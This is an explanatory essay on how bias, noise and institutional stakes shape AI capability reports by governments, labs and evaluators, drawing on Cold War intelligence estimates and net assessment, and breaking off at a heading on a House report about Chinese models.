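# Reliability and bias of government and laboratory assessments of AI capabilities

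## Who assesses AI capabilities, and what can go wrong

A capability report is any published account of what an AI system can do, from a page in an intelligence document to a long set of test results that a company releases with a new model. Governments use these reports to decide on budgets, export rules and safeguards. Companies use them to sell models and to argue that a model is safe to release. Most of the people who write them therefore have a stake in the findings. The findings may still be true, but readers have reason to ask how the authors reached them. To judge that, readers need some background on the authors and the tests.

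### The authors and their stakes

Intelligence agencies write threat assessments, which estimate the harm an adversary or a technology could do but don't weigh the strengths of the agencies' own side. The main public one in the US is the *Annual Threat Assessment* of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), which the agencies write under an act of Congress and which mostly covers the year ahead. It promises "nuanced, independent, and unvarnished intelligence". The 2026 edition describes AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China as "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). An agency strengthens its case for money and attention by describing a large threat, and it risks losing the president's favour if it contradicts his policy.

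Government testing bodies test AI models and publish evaluations of them. These bodies include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI changed its name in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate as evaluating American and adversary systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI).

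CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. A bill in Congress would double that, and its sponsor thinks the real need is closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times. CAISI therefore has a good deal of money to gain, and it also risks losing the ability to publish its findings. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

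Laboratories (the companies that build the models) publish a system card, which some call a model card or model report, with each major release. Strong results in the card help sell the model. But strong results on dangerous skills can mean the model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards, and these take time and money.

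Independent evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI test models and publish reports and benchmark scores. They are funded mainly by donations. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it does use a significant number of free tokens from them (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and companies bill by the token). Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026. These groups depend on the confidence of a few large donors and the goodwill of the companies whose models they need to access.

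### How a capability test works

Threat assessments rely on analysts' judgement, while the other documents rely largely on tests, most of which follow one pattern. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this pattern plainly. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

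The evaluator first decides what the test is for, since comparing two models and judging whether one of them could help a hacker require different tasks. The evaluator then chooses a set of tasks, often a few hundred questions or jobs with checkable results. SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used example, consists of 500 real software problems, and automated checks show whether the model's fix works. Tasks that every model passes or every model fails are not useful for comparison. Tasks that appeared in a model's training data are not useful either, because the model may be recalling the answers. Some evaluators guard against this with a held-out benchmark, whose questions they keep private.

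The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator uses prompts, tools, a computing budget and extra training to bring out what the model can do. A model that fails with a vague instruction and no tools may succeed with a clear instruction and a code editor. Evaluators usually try many set-ups before they settle on one. If they adjust the set-up on the same tasks whose results they report, the results partly reflect those adjustments. The Network ranks this error among the most common and most consequential. Its rule of thumb is to adjust the set-up on 70–80% of the tasks and report results only for the rest.

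Scoring requires some judgment. An answer key or a program can mark some tasks, but essays and open-ended work need a human or a second language model as judge. The evaluator must also decide how many attempts to allow. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all of them work is *p*^*k*. With *p* at one half and five attempts, these are about 97% and 3%. The gap is smaller on real benchmarks, which mix easy and hard tasks, but it is still large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports three scores for one coding model, all of them correct: 34.4% of tasks solved on a first attempt, 52.9% when at least one of five attempts had to work, and 15.5% when all five had to work.

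Last, interpreting a score requires a comparison. A score of 10% is poor if experts score 90%, but not if they score 5%. Evaluators use either a human baseline or a reference model, as CAISI does when it compares Chinese models with American ones.

The Network's guide stops there and does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces CAISI's draft guidance, which includes a further stage for analysing and reporting results. That stage matters because an evaluator can run a careful test and still mislead people with the write-up.

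### Reliability and bias

A capability test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and biased if its errors lean in one direction. A kitchen scale that shows a different weight every time is unreliable. One that always shows 50 grams too little is biased, and weighing the flour ten times won't correct the error.

AI test scores are not fully reliable because they vary between runs of the same system. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. The gap between the best and worst runs of a single combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's deliberate randomness to zero did not remove the variation. If a company runs each model once and reports a two-point gain, the result is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

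Other variation looks like noise but is closer to bias. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers gave one model the same coding tasks on machines with different amounts of memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher on the machines with the most resources than on those with the least. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes, and the score changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it had failed before, for instance by installing large software packages that the small machines couldn't hold. Anyone who repeats the test on the small machines will get the low score again and may mistake this for confirmation. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points until the evaluator has documented and matched the machines.

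The largest effect of this kind comes from the number of tokens a model may use on each task. UK AISI measured it using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's time horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. Repeating the test at the smaller budget would still have given about 40 minutes. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed budget most understates the capabilities of the models that governments most want to understand. It also understates the speed of progress, since AISI's trend line for the past year's leading models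 was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

### What goes into a reported score

It helps to write the pieces down as a sum:

reported capability = true capability − elicitation shortfall + selection effect + noise

True capability is the score the model would reach if a skilled person ran it with the tools and budget that a determined user could afford. This score depends on how determined and how rich the user is assumed to be. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues for publishing a curve that shows capability at each level of compute instead of a single number. The sum still applies at any one point on the curve.

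The elicitation shortfall is the capability that the tester failed to bring out. It is negative when the measured score is higher than the true one, which can happen if the model saw the answers in training or found a solution file left in the test environment.

The selection effect comes from choosing which results to show, and noise alone can produce it. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, ten runs of one model averaged 31.4%, and the best scored 32.4%. For another model, the average was 63.5% and the best 65.0%. Reporting only the best run would have added a point or more, even though every reported figure was accurate. An author who can also choose among benchmarks and set-ups could raise the reported score further.

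Noise averages out to zero over many repeats, and the smaller it is, the more reliable the assessment. Bias is the error that remains, equal to the selection effect minus the elicitation shortfall. These two effects can cancel, so a test that makes little effort to elicit a model's capabilities may still produce the right number by luck if the results are chosen to flatter the model. A reader who sees only the number can't tell whether this has happened.

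In a hypothetical case, a company's model has a true success rate of 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and the company's policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%. Two teams report on the model in the same month.

| Percentage points | Launch post | Safety filing |
|---|---|---|
| True capability | 60 | 60 |
| Elicitation shortfall | −3 | −18 |
| Selection effect | +5 | −4 |
| Noise | +1 | −1 |
| Reported capability | 63 | 37 |

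The launch team spent weeks on prompts and tools, allowed a large token budget, and published the best result from several set-ups. The safety team had four days, used a standard prompt with a small token budget, and reported the one set-up its protocol specified, which happened to be among the weakest. Neither team invented a figure, and each could defend every step. The results differ by 26 points, of which 15 come from elicitation, 9 from selection and 2 from noise. Repeating both tests would reduce only the noise. The filing places the model 13 points below the threshold, but it is actually 10 points above.

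### Which way the error leans

In this case the company gains from a high score with customers and from a low one with a regulator. To correct a report for its author's stake, even roughly, one therefore has to know whom the author was writing for. The same goes for governments. An agency will probably be blamed less for warning of a foreign threat that never arrives than for missing a real one, which pushes its estimates up. A testing body with a mandate like CAISI's may please its superiors both by finding that a Chinese model is dangerous and by finding that it lags behind American ones.

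It also matters where bias enters an assessment, because different evidence exposes it at different stages. Bias in measurement comes from the elicitation, and catching it takes a second tester with access to the model and a better set-up. Second testers are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences give an idea of how much scores depend on the tester's choices, but they don't prove bias, since organisations also use different set-ups for innocent reasons.

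Evaluators can reduce bias from selective reporting by listing every test they ran or, better, by preregistering, which means fixing their experiments before they use the model. Rerunning the published tests doesn't help, because the bias comes from leaving other tests out. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that even rigorous evaluations can mislead when reported selectively, and that developers have a vested interest in favourable results. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully each disclosed various matters, and the average score for disclosing who chose and paid the evaluators was 0.15.

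Biased wording misrepresents a result without changing the score. Suppose the invented company writes that its model "cannot carry out serious attacks". This is a rule-out claim, which infers from failed tests that the model lacks an ability. A score of 37% on a tight budget doesn't support that claim. By AISI's reasoning, 37% is only a lower bound if the model was still solving more tasks with each increase in budget when the tester stopped.

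A careful reader can sometimes detect this sort of bias from the document alone. In the foreword to the 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community attributes the success of border enforcement to "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border". A few pages later, in the section on migration, the agencies give the same border statistics but write more cautiously that perceptions of stricter policy and enforcement "contributed to" the fall in migrant encounters.

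## How threat assessments differ from balance assessments

Threat assessments leave out the strengths of the analysts' own side. For a balance assessment, analysts compare both sides' strengths and weaknesses and work out how each would respond to the other. A rival's new missile can therefore look alarming in a threat assessment but minor in a balance assessment, if the analysts' own side can already shoot it down.

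Americans call balance assessment "net assessment". Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, was its main developer. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) quotes Marshall's 1973 memos setting out the method. He wrote that a net assessment differs from an intelligence threat assessment because its inputs include American forces, programmes and policies. A net assessment should tell senior officials whether the US has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse, and what causes it. An agency that studies only the adversary can't say how big the problem is, because that depends on what the US can do about it.

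In *Net Assessment*, a guide for military officers, Bracken (2006) explains the word "net" by analogy with net profit, which is a company's revenue minus its costs. A threat assessment, by that analogy, is like a report of only the revenue or only the costs.

Governments tend to assess their own forces and their adversaries' forces in different offices. According to Dahl (2015), in *A Homeland Security Net Assessment Needed Now!*, intelligence agencies usually refrain from analysing their own side's forces, while the military planners who know those forces can't be sure they have seen the best intelligence on the enemy. Bracken gives the example of the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose analysts overrated Soviet bombers in the 1950s because the few officials who knew about the planes' unreliable engines couldn't tell them.

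The *Annual Threat Assessment* covers only one side of the balance by design. The U.S. Intelligence Community promises in the report to focus on "the most direct, serious threats to the U.S." The chapters cover the homeland, technology, weapons and world regions, but not American capabilities.

### How analysts carry out a net assessment

Net assessment has no fixed procedure, and Bracken calls it a practice rather than a science. But his guide and Skypek's outline share most of their steps.

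Analysts begin by choosing which competition to assess, which may be in a region, such as the Middle East, or in a type of force, such as navies or nuclear weapons. This choice can determine the result before any analysis begins. In Bracken's example, General Motors in the 1970s thought it was competing with Ford and Chrysler, which bought the same steel and hired from the same labour market. It understood both of them well, but lost market share to Toyota and Nissan for thirty years.

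A balance assessment next examines trends, over decades where possible. Bracken observed in 2006 that China's military capacity changed little from one year to the next, yet over twenty years the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan had risen from almost none to more than 800. Analysts who compare each year only with the last can miss a change of that size. They can also use trends to anticipate a sudden shift. Skypek imagines a country that buys combat aircraft for ten years but can't afford precision bombs for them. Once its economy grows and it buys the bombs, its neighbours soon face a much stronger air force.

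Analysts then look for asymmetries, or ways the two sides differ. One country may be stronger in the air and its neighbour stronger on land and at sea, so each prepares for a different war. The two sides' organisations may also differ. Bracken writes that the Soviet Union never matched its weapons spending neatly to American weaknesses, because design bureaus with political influence took a disproportionate share of the money. Analysts who assumed that a single rational planner in Moscow made the decisions misread what the weapons were for.

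Analysts need to study each side's view of the balance separately from the actual balance, because leaders act on what they believe the balance to be. In the summer of 1941 the journalist John Gunther interviewed leaders in six countries, and that October he declared Britain the strongest military power in Asia. Britain was a distant third behind the US and Japan, as the fighting showed within months.

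Finally, analysts project the trends forward and test them in scenarios that may run twenty to twenty-five years ahead. They often use war games, in which one team plays the adversary, another plays the US and its allies, and a third referees. Playing the adversary makes it harder to assume that the other side thinks as Americans do.

The long horizon is deliberate. Most national security work follows either the news or an administration's four or eight years, and Bracken argues that work on either schedule misses slow changes.

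### Why it avoids simple counts and policy advice

Counts of tanks or missiles are easy to misread. Marshall's favourite example was the German attack on France in 1940, when the two sides had roughly equal forces and equipment, but the Germans won within weeks because they had found better ways to use theirs. Still, Skypek notes that the larger force has won most wars, and net assessors use force counts as one kind of evidence among several.

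Bracken distrusts elaborate computer models for a similar reason. Their builders often make assumptions to keep the model workable, and the results rarely show how uncertain the links between the variables are. He prefers to use simple models and think at length about what they mean. One of his examples also comes from 1940, when a British team analysed fighter losses over France in what its leader called "an impromptu two-hour study". The study helped persuade the government to evacuate its army instead of reinforcing it.

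Marshall also wanted net assessors to diagnose problems and leave the remedies to policymakers. He said in an interview quoted by Dahl that having to give policy advice can "corrupt the analysis", because people favour certain policies and then bend the evidence to support them. For example, an analyst who recommends a new weapon then has a reason to exaggerate the threat it is meant to counter.

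This rule limits bias but does not eliminate it. Analysts can favour a policy without writing it down, and they can steer readers towards it by choosing which competition to assess. A diagnosis without advice may also be too general for anyone to object to. Dahl cites a critic who suspected that Marshall's approach had survived so many administrations because it was "so oracular and nebulous".

### What the 2026 threat assessment says about AI

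AI has moved towards the centre of the annual assessment. Defense One compared three editions and found that the 2024 edition covered AI's possible uses in weapons development, surveillance and fake content. The 2025 edition highlighted Russia's use of AI on the battlefield and China's strategy for overtaking the US by 2030. In 2026 the agencies treated AI less as a separate threat than as something that affects all the other threats.

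The 2026 edition has a section of about a page on AI and a few remarks elsewhere. Most of these are about threats, but some belong in a balance assessment.

| What the agencies write | Type | What a full balance would add |
|---|---|---|
| China aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030 | Threat | Its chance of success |
| China is driving AI adoption at scale with its talent, data, state funding and foreign partnerships | Threat | The same facts about the US |
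| AI could help design weapons and influence cyber operations, and has already influenced targeting in war | Threat | Who gains more from it, and which defences work |
| China is the most capable competitor in AI | Threat (it ranks rivals) | The distance between China and the US |
| Other powers' progress is challenging American economic and security advantages | Balance | The size of the advantages and the speed of the change |
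| America's lead, including in chip design, is driving other powers to build their own AI industries | Balance | How far they have got |
| China is trying to depend less on the US for semiconductors and AI | Balance | How dependent it is now |

The sentence about America's lead comes closest to net assessment because it describes how American strength provokes a response. The agencies also write, in their chapter on China, that Beijing has long believed Washington is trying to contain it. A net assessor would connect these observations. A government that expects containment has reason to build its own chips even at a high price, so American pressure may both slow Chinese AI now and strengthen China's chip industry later. The agencies do not make that argument, and they give no figure for the gap between the two countries.

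Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. She said that both attackers and defenders will use AI to work faster and more effectively in cyberspace (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). That is a statement about a balance, but her only example was an attack in August 2025, in which hackers used an AI tool to extort government bodies, health services and religious institutions. Defense One reported that she said China ran the operation, but the official transcript names no country and so does not support counting the case as evidence of Chinese capability.

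### Chinese AI assessed both ways

An analyst writing a threat assessment of a Chinese open-weight model, for example, would start with what it lets an attacker do. Once attackers have downloaded the model, no company can refuse their requests, watch for misuse or close their account. They can retrain it to remove its refusals and run as many copies as their hardware allows. They could use those copies to search for software flaws, write convincing fraudulent emails or carry out extortion like the 2025 case. The analyst would then look for a target where this would do great harm, such as a hospital with old software, and would conclude that Chinese laboratories are handing dangerous tools to criminals and hostile states.

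Each step in that argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the defenders, who can download the same model and may also have better ones. Suppose an open-weight model matches the hacking skills of the best closed American model six months after the closed one appears. A threat analyst would conclude that attackers will have those skills in six months. An analyst assessing the balance would add that defenders have six months to find and fix the flaws that the open-weight model will later expose. Whether that is long enough depends largely on how quickly hospitals install the fixes, which analysts cannot learn by studying China.

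The choice of competition also matters. The contest between attackers and defenders differs from the one between China and the US, since a Russian gang could use a Chinese model against a company in Shanghai. To assess the contest between the two countries, an analyst would compare their models, chips, energy, adoption and talent.

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years, but the gap in chips looks much wider. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

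China has plenty of energy, which helps it run inefficient chips but can't replace chips it doesn't have. The American agencies describe Chinese strengths in adoption and talent without measuring them or comparing them with American ones, so an analyst who relied on their report could not complete half of those comparisons.

An analyst might tentatively conclude that chips are China's main weakness and energy is one of its strengths. If American companies find electricity harder to obtain than chips, the two countries have opposite bottlenecks, and the future balance depends on which country resolves its bottleneck first. This analysis would be more informative to a policymaker than a list of Chinese capabilities, but it is also easier to get wrong.

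### How each form goes wrong

Threat assessments are prone to one-sided worst cases, largely because they describe what a group "could" do. Suppose a catastrophic attack requires a group to obtain a suitable model, decide to attack, get past the defences and then cause lasting harm, and that each step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of all four happening is about 6%. Analysts who write that the group "could" complete each step are correct, but they may still give the impression that the attack is likely. Agencies also lean towards the worst case because they fear missing a real attack. Worst cases are still worth studying when the harm would be extreme, as long as analysts also estimate how likely they are.

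Balance assessments are prone to false precision because a comparison seems to require a total. Suppose an analyst sets the US at 100 on each of the five factors and gives China these invented scores: 90 for models, 10 for chips, 150 for energy, 110 for adoption and 100 for talent. With equal weights, China's total is 92. If chips count for half and the other four share the rest equally, the total falls to about 61. If chips count for only a tenth, it rises to about 102, which puts China ahead even though neither country has changed. Adding the scores also implies that spare electricity can make up for missing chips, but a data centre needs both.

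Real measurements carry a milder form of the same risk. Epoch AI's 7% figure compares two sites, so it would be a mistake to read it as the ratio between the two countries' total computing capacity. That ratio depends on how many large sites each country has and how much capacity its companies use abroad.

Self-flattery is harder to spot because it usually comes from information about one's own side. Skypek cites Eliot Cohen, a former aide in Marshall's office, on the armed services' reluctance to give a civilian office assessments critical of American readiness. An official comparing American and Chinese AI would face a similar difficulty with American laboratories, which have little reason to volunteer their security lapses or failed training runs. Analysts can also flatter their own side through the measures they choose. An American analyst may prefer to compare computing capacity, while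 a Chinese analyst may prefer to compare how widely factories use AI.

Marshall's office mostly attracted the opposite complaint. Dahl reports that one critic called it "a full-time office of threat inflation" and that others thought it exaggerated the danger from China. Marshall conceded that his staff tended to look at "not very happy futures". Comparing both sides evidently doesn't guarantee a moderate conclusion. The office's errors were also hard to catch because it kept most of its work classified and often wrote about a future decades away. Its supporters credit it with early warning of China's rise, while its critics say it missed the growing threat of terrorism before the 11 September 2001 attacks.

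### The Office of Net Assessment since 2025

On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. In a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), he reassigned its civilian employees to other posts, sent its military staff back to their services and cancelled related contracts. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) describes the office as small and often secretive. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called for an urgent review of the decision.

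In a statement that Small Wars Journal (2025) published, the Pentagon announced the closure and a plan to rebuild the office "in alignment with the Department's strategic priorities". RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that politics was at least part of the reason for the closure. It cites a social media post from the following day in which the Defense Department accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", President Trump's term for the allegations that his 2016 campaign had worked with Russia. The post is good evidence of a political grievance, but it doesn't show how much that grievance influenced the decision.

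The US government had closed such offices before. President Eisenhower set up a group in 1953 to estimate the results of a nuclear war between the US and the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, had it abolished because he thought it duplicated other work. The Carter administration later closed a Pentagon office that compared American and Soviet weapons technology.

Hegseth's closure of the Office of Net Assessment seems to have been temporary. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*, citing a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025, records that he restored the office with a smaller budget. The entry lists no director after James Baker, whose term ended the day Hegseth ordered the closure. Even if the office is working again, outsiders may not learn whether it is comparing American and Chinese AI, because it has kept much of its work secret.

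## How budgets, policy and negotiations shape official assessments

Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment by written order, but officials usually influence assessments less openly. Scholars call an assessment politicized when it is shaped by the policy that its writers or their superiors want. Sometimes a superior orders the change, and sometimes analysts write what they expect will please their superiors. The pressure can come from a budget, a policy or a negotiation. The best evidence on all three comes from the Cold War, because the US has declassified many of its estimates from that period and historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union actually built.

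### Budgets and the missile gap

In the 1950s each American armed service supplied most of the figures on its Soviet counterpart, so the officers who wanted more American bombers also estimated how many bombers the Soviet Union would build. This arrangement can push estimates up even if everyone is honest. Analysts have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, and Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how they chose the more threatening ones out of prudence.

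From 1955 to 1957, the U.S. intelligence agencies' joint national estimates projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers. By 1958, photographs from U-2 spy planes and a CIA study of aircraft factories had ended the "bomber gap" scare, but a scare about missiles had begun.

Until early 1957 the agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, the agencies moved the date earlier, to 1958 or 1959, and raised their forecasts of the number of missiles. Most of the figures below are Garthoff's. The February 1960 forecast comes from the *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

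| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Number later found |
|---|---|---|
| National, December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| National, February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| National, August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | About 209 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| National, October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| National, October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

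Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961, and that September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. One of his four reasons was that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But a bluffing country would have behaved the same way, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing. He boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

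The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that story and examines who gained from the error. The Air Force had an institutional interest in the Soviet missile force appearing large, and Democrats, including the presidential candidate John F. Kennedy, could accuse a Republican government of falling behind. Much of the confusion came from politicians comparing the agencies' estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the US planned to build. It was only in January 1960 that the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress he was now giving it an estimate of what the Soviets probably would do.

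Budgets seem to better explain why the Air Force's estimates were higher than everyone else's than why most of the agencies' estimates were too high. Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower and more accurate figures, but both services competed with the Air Force for money, so low figures may have suited them. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet in early 1960 it was still predicting 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961.

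A recent funding request rested on a similar claim about a rival. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued a report whose top recommendation was that lawmakers "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at every mental task. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI".

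According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommend the American programme, and gives no evidence of a Chinese race. China's State Council did set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its target for the size of the industry, equal to about $190 billion today, was lower than one forecast of the American market for the same year. The commission also made the basic mistakes of referring to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calling the company OpenAI a "closed model".

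These mistakes are good reasons to distrust the report, but they don't show whether China was racing, and Obsolete does not claim that it wasn't. In a reply appended to the article, the writer Gwern Branwen summarises the physicist Steve Hsu, who had met officials, investors and researchers in China and found no interest in an AI arms race. Hsu had long talked up Chinese science, so his account carries more weight than it would from someone who had always doubted the threat, but it rests on one man's conversations in 2024. According to the same summary, the Chinese expected to let the Americans go first and then catch up cheaply. The rapid progress of Chinese models since then fits that plan as well as it fits a race.

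Unlike the Air Force, the commission would not have received the money it asked Congress to spend, and its members may simply have believed what they wrote. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, distinguishes threat inflation, in which people knowingly exaggerate a danger to persuade others, from threat emphasis, in which they sincerely believe the danger is great and use fear to make others act. She points out that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intent. In either case, a reader still has to check the evidence, because officials can be wrong about a danger they sincerely believe in.

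### Policy, Team B and Iraq

Policymakers sometimes pressure analysts directly. In June 1969 national security adviser Henry Kissinger pressed CIA director Richard Helms over a draft finding that a new Soviet missile did not carry several independently aimed warheads. Defense secretary Melvin Laird had recently said otherwise in public. Helms had the wording revised but kept the finding, which proved correct. A few months later Laird's office objected to a paragraph in which analysts judged that the Soviet Union could not hope to attack the US without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Helms deleted it, and the State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a dissent.

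In 1976, pressure on the national intelligence estimates came through a rival report. Several members of a presidential advisory board opposed détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, and thought the estimates were complacent. They proposed that outsiders who were more sceptical of Soviet aims should see the same secret evidence and write their own estimate. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed, and the outsiders became known as Team B.

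Team B concluded that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. It predicted that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also predicted a mobile missile-defence system that they never fielded. Team B found no evidence that the Soviets were developing a new way to detect submarines, and treated the lack of evidence as ominous. It denied that the economy was limiting Soviet forces, although Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending. Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and calling for radical disarmament.

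Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. He had worked on national estimates at the CIA and later on arms control talks, so he had reasons to dislike an attack on both. But the figures support his judgment, since the official estimates that Team B called complacent were generally already too high.

Steven Rosen, a Harvard professor who commented on Garthoff's chapter, defends Team B. He concedes that some of its projections were wrong but values the exercise for forcing analysts to face ideas they disliked. He thinks it made them see that Soviet leaders viewed nuclear weapons differently than Americans did. The agencies' critics also had reason to complain, because the agencies had underestimated the Soviet missile force for most of the 1960s (see the last rows of the table). The exercise might have been more useful if the two teams had fully argued out their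 differences, but it ended before they did, and someone leaked Team B's conclusions to the press.

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq is the best-known later case. US intelligence agencies wrote it in about three weeks, while Congress was preparing to vote on war. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and could have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no weapons stockpiles and that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

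In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the intelligence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments, but it found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change them. Three Democratic members did not think this settled the question of pressure. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb also found no judgment that analysts had changed under political pressure, though it acknowledged that they had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. Neither review covered how the administration had used the intelligence in public. There is some evidence of deliberate salesmanship there, at least after the war began. Rosenberg quotes a memo in which Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, told his staff to "keep elevating the threat".

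### Pressure or shared assumptions

Richard Betts, a political scientist who also commented on Garthoff's chapter, thinks that deliberate corruption of the CIA's analysis was rare during the Cold War. He thinks analysts more often slanted their work without knowing it, because everyone who has learned anything about the world has assumptions about how it works, and these can bias them even without pressure. He would set competing biases against each other openly, which he thought Team B should have done.

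Robert Jervis similarly argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that analysts' belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was a reasonable inference from its past behaviour and its obstruction of inspectors. Better analysis would have made them less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed the same thing, though the White House could not have put the same pressure on them.

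Joshua Rovner gives more weight to politics in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). He argues that leaders tend to politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and face serious opposition at home. Intelligence helps them because the public assumes that intelligence agencies know things that critics don't. His account explains when politicization happens, which a general theory of human bias does not. By his reasoning, analysts face the least pressure when a leader has not yet taken a position or when few people oppose the leader's position.

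The agencies' response to new evidence is the most useful way to distinguish the two accounts. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in the months before the invasion, yet the agencies did not revise their estimate. Shared assumptions can explain why the agencies believed in October 2002 that Iraq had the weapons. They explain less well why nobody had seriously reopened the question by March 2003, when the administration had all but decided on war, so the other account may better explain that later period.

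Superiors can also protect an assumption that their analysts have begun to doubt. In June 1988 CIA analysts saw a good chance that Gorbachev would cut his forces unilaterally by the end of the decade. A national estimate that November dismissed the possibility of anything beyond a few gestures for political effect. In early December Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Garthoff writes that Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, often kept the analysts' view of Gorbachev out of national estimates because he disagreed with it. Gates seems to have believed his own view, so this was bias without dishonesty, but the view's influence came more from his rank than from the evidence.

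### The House report on Chinese models

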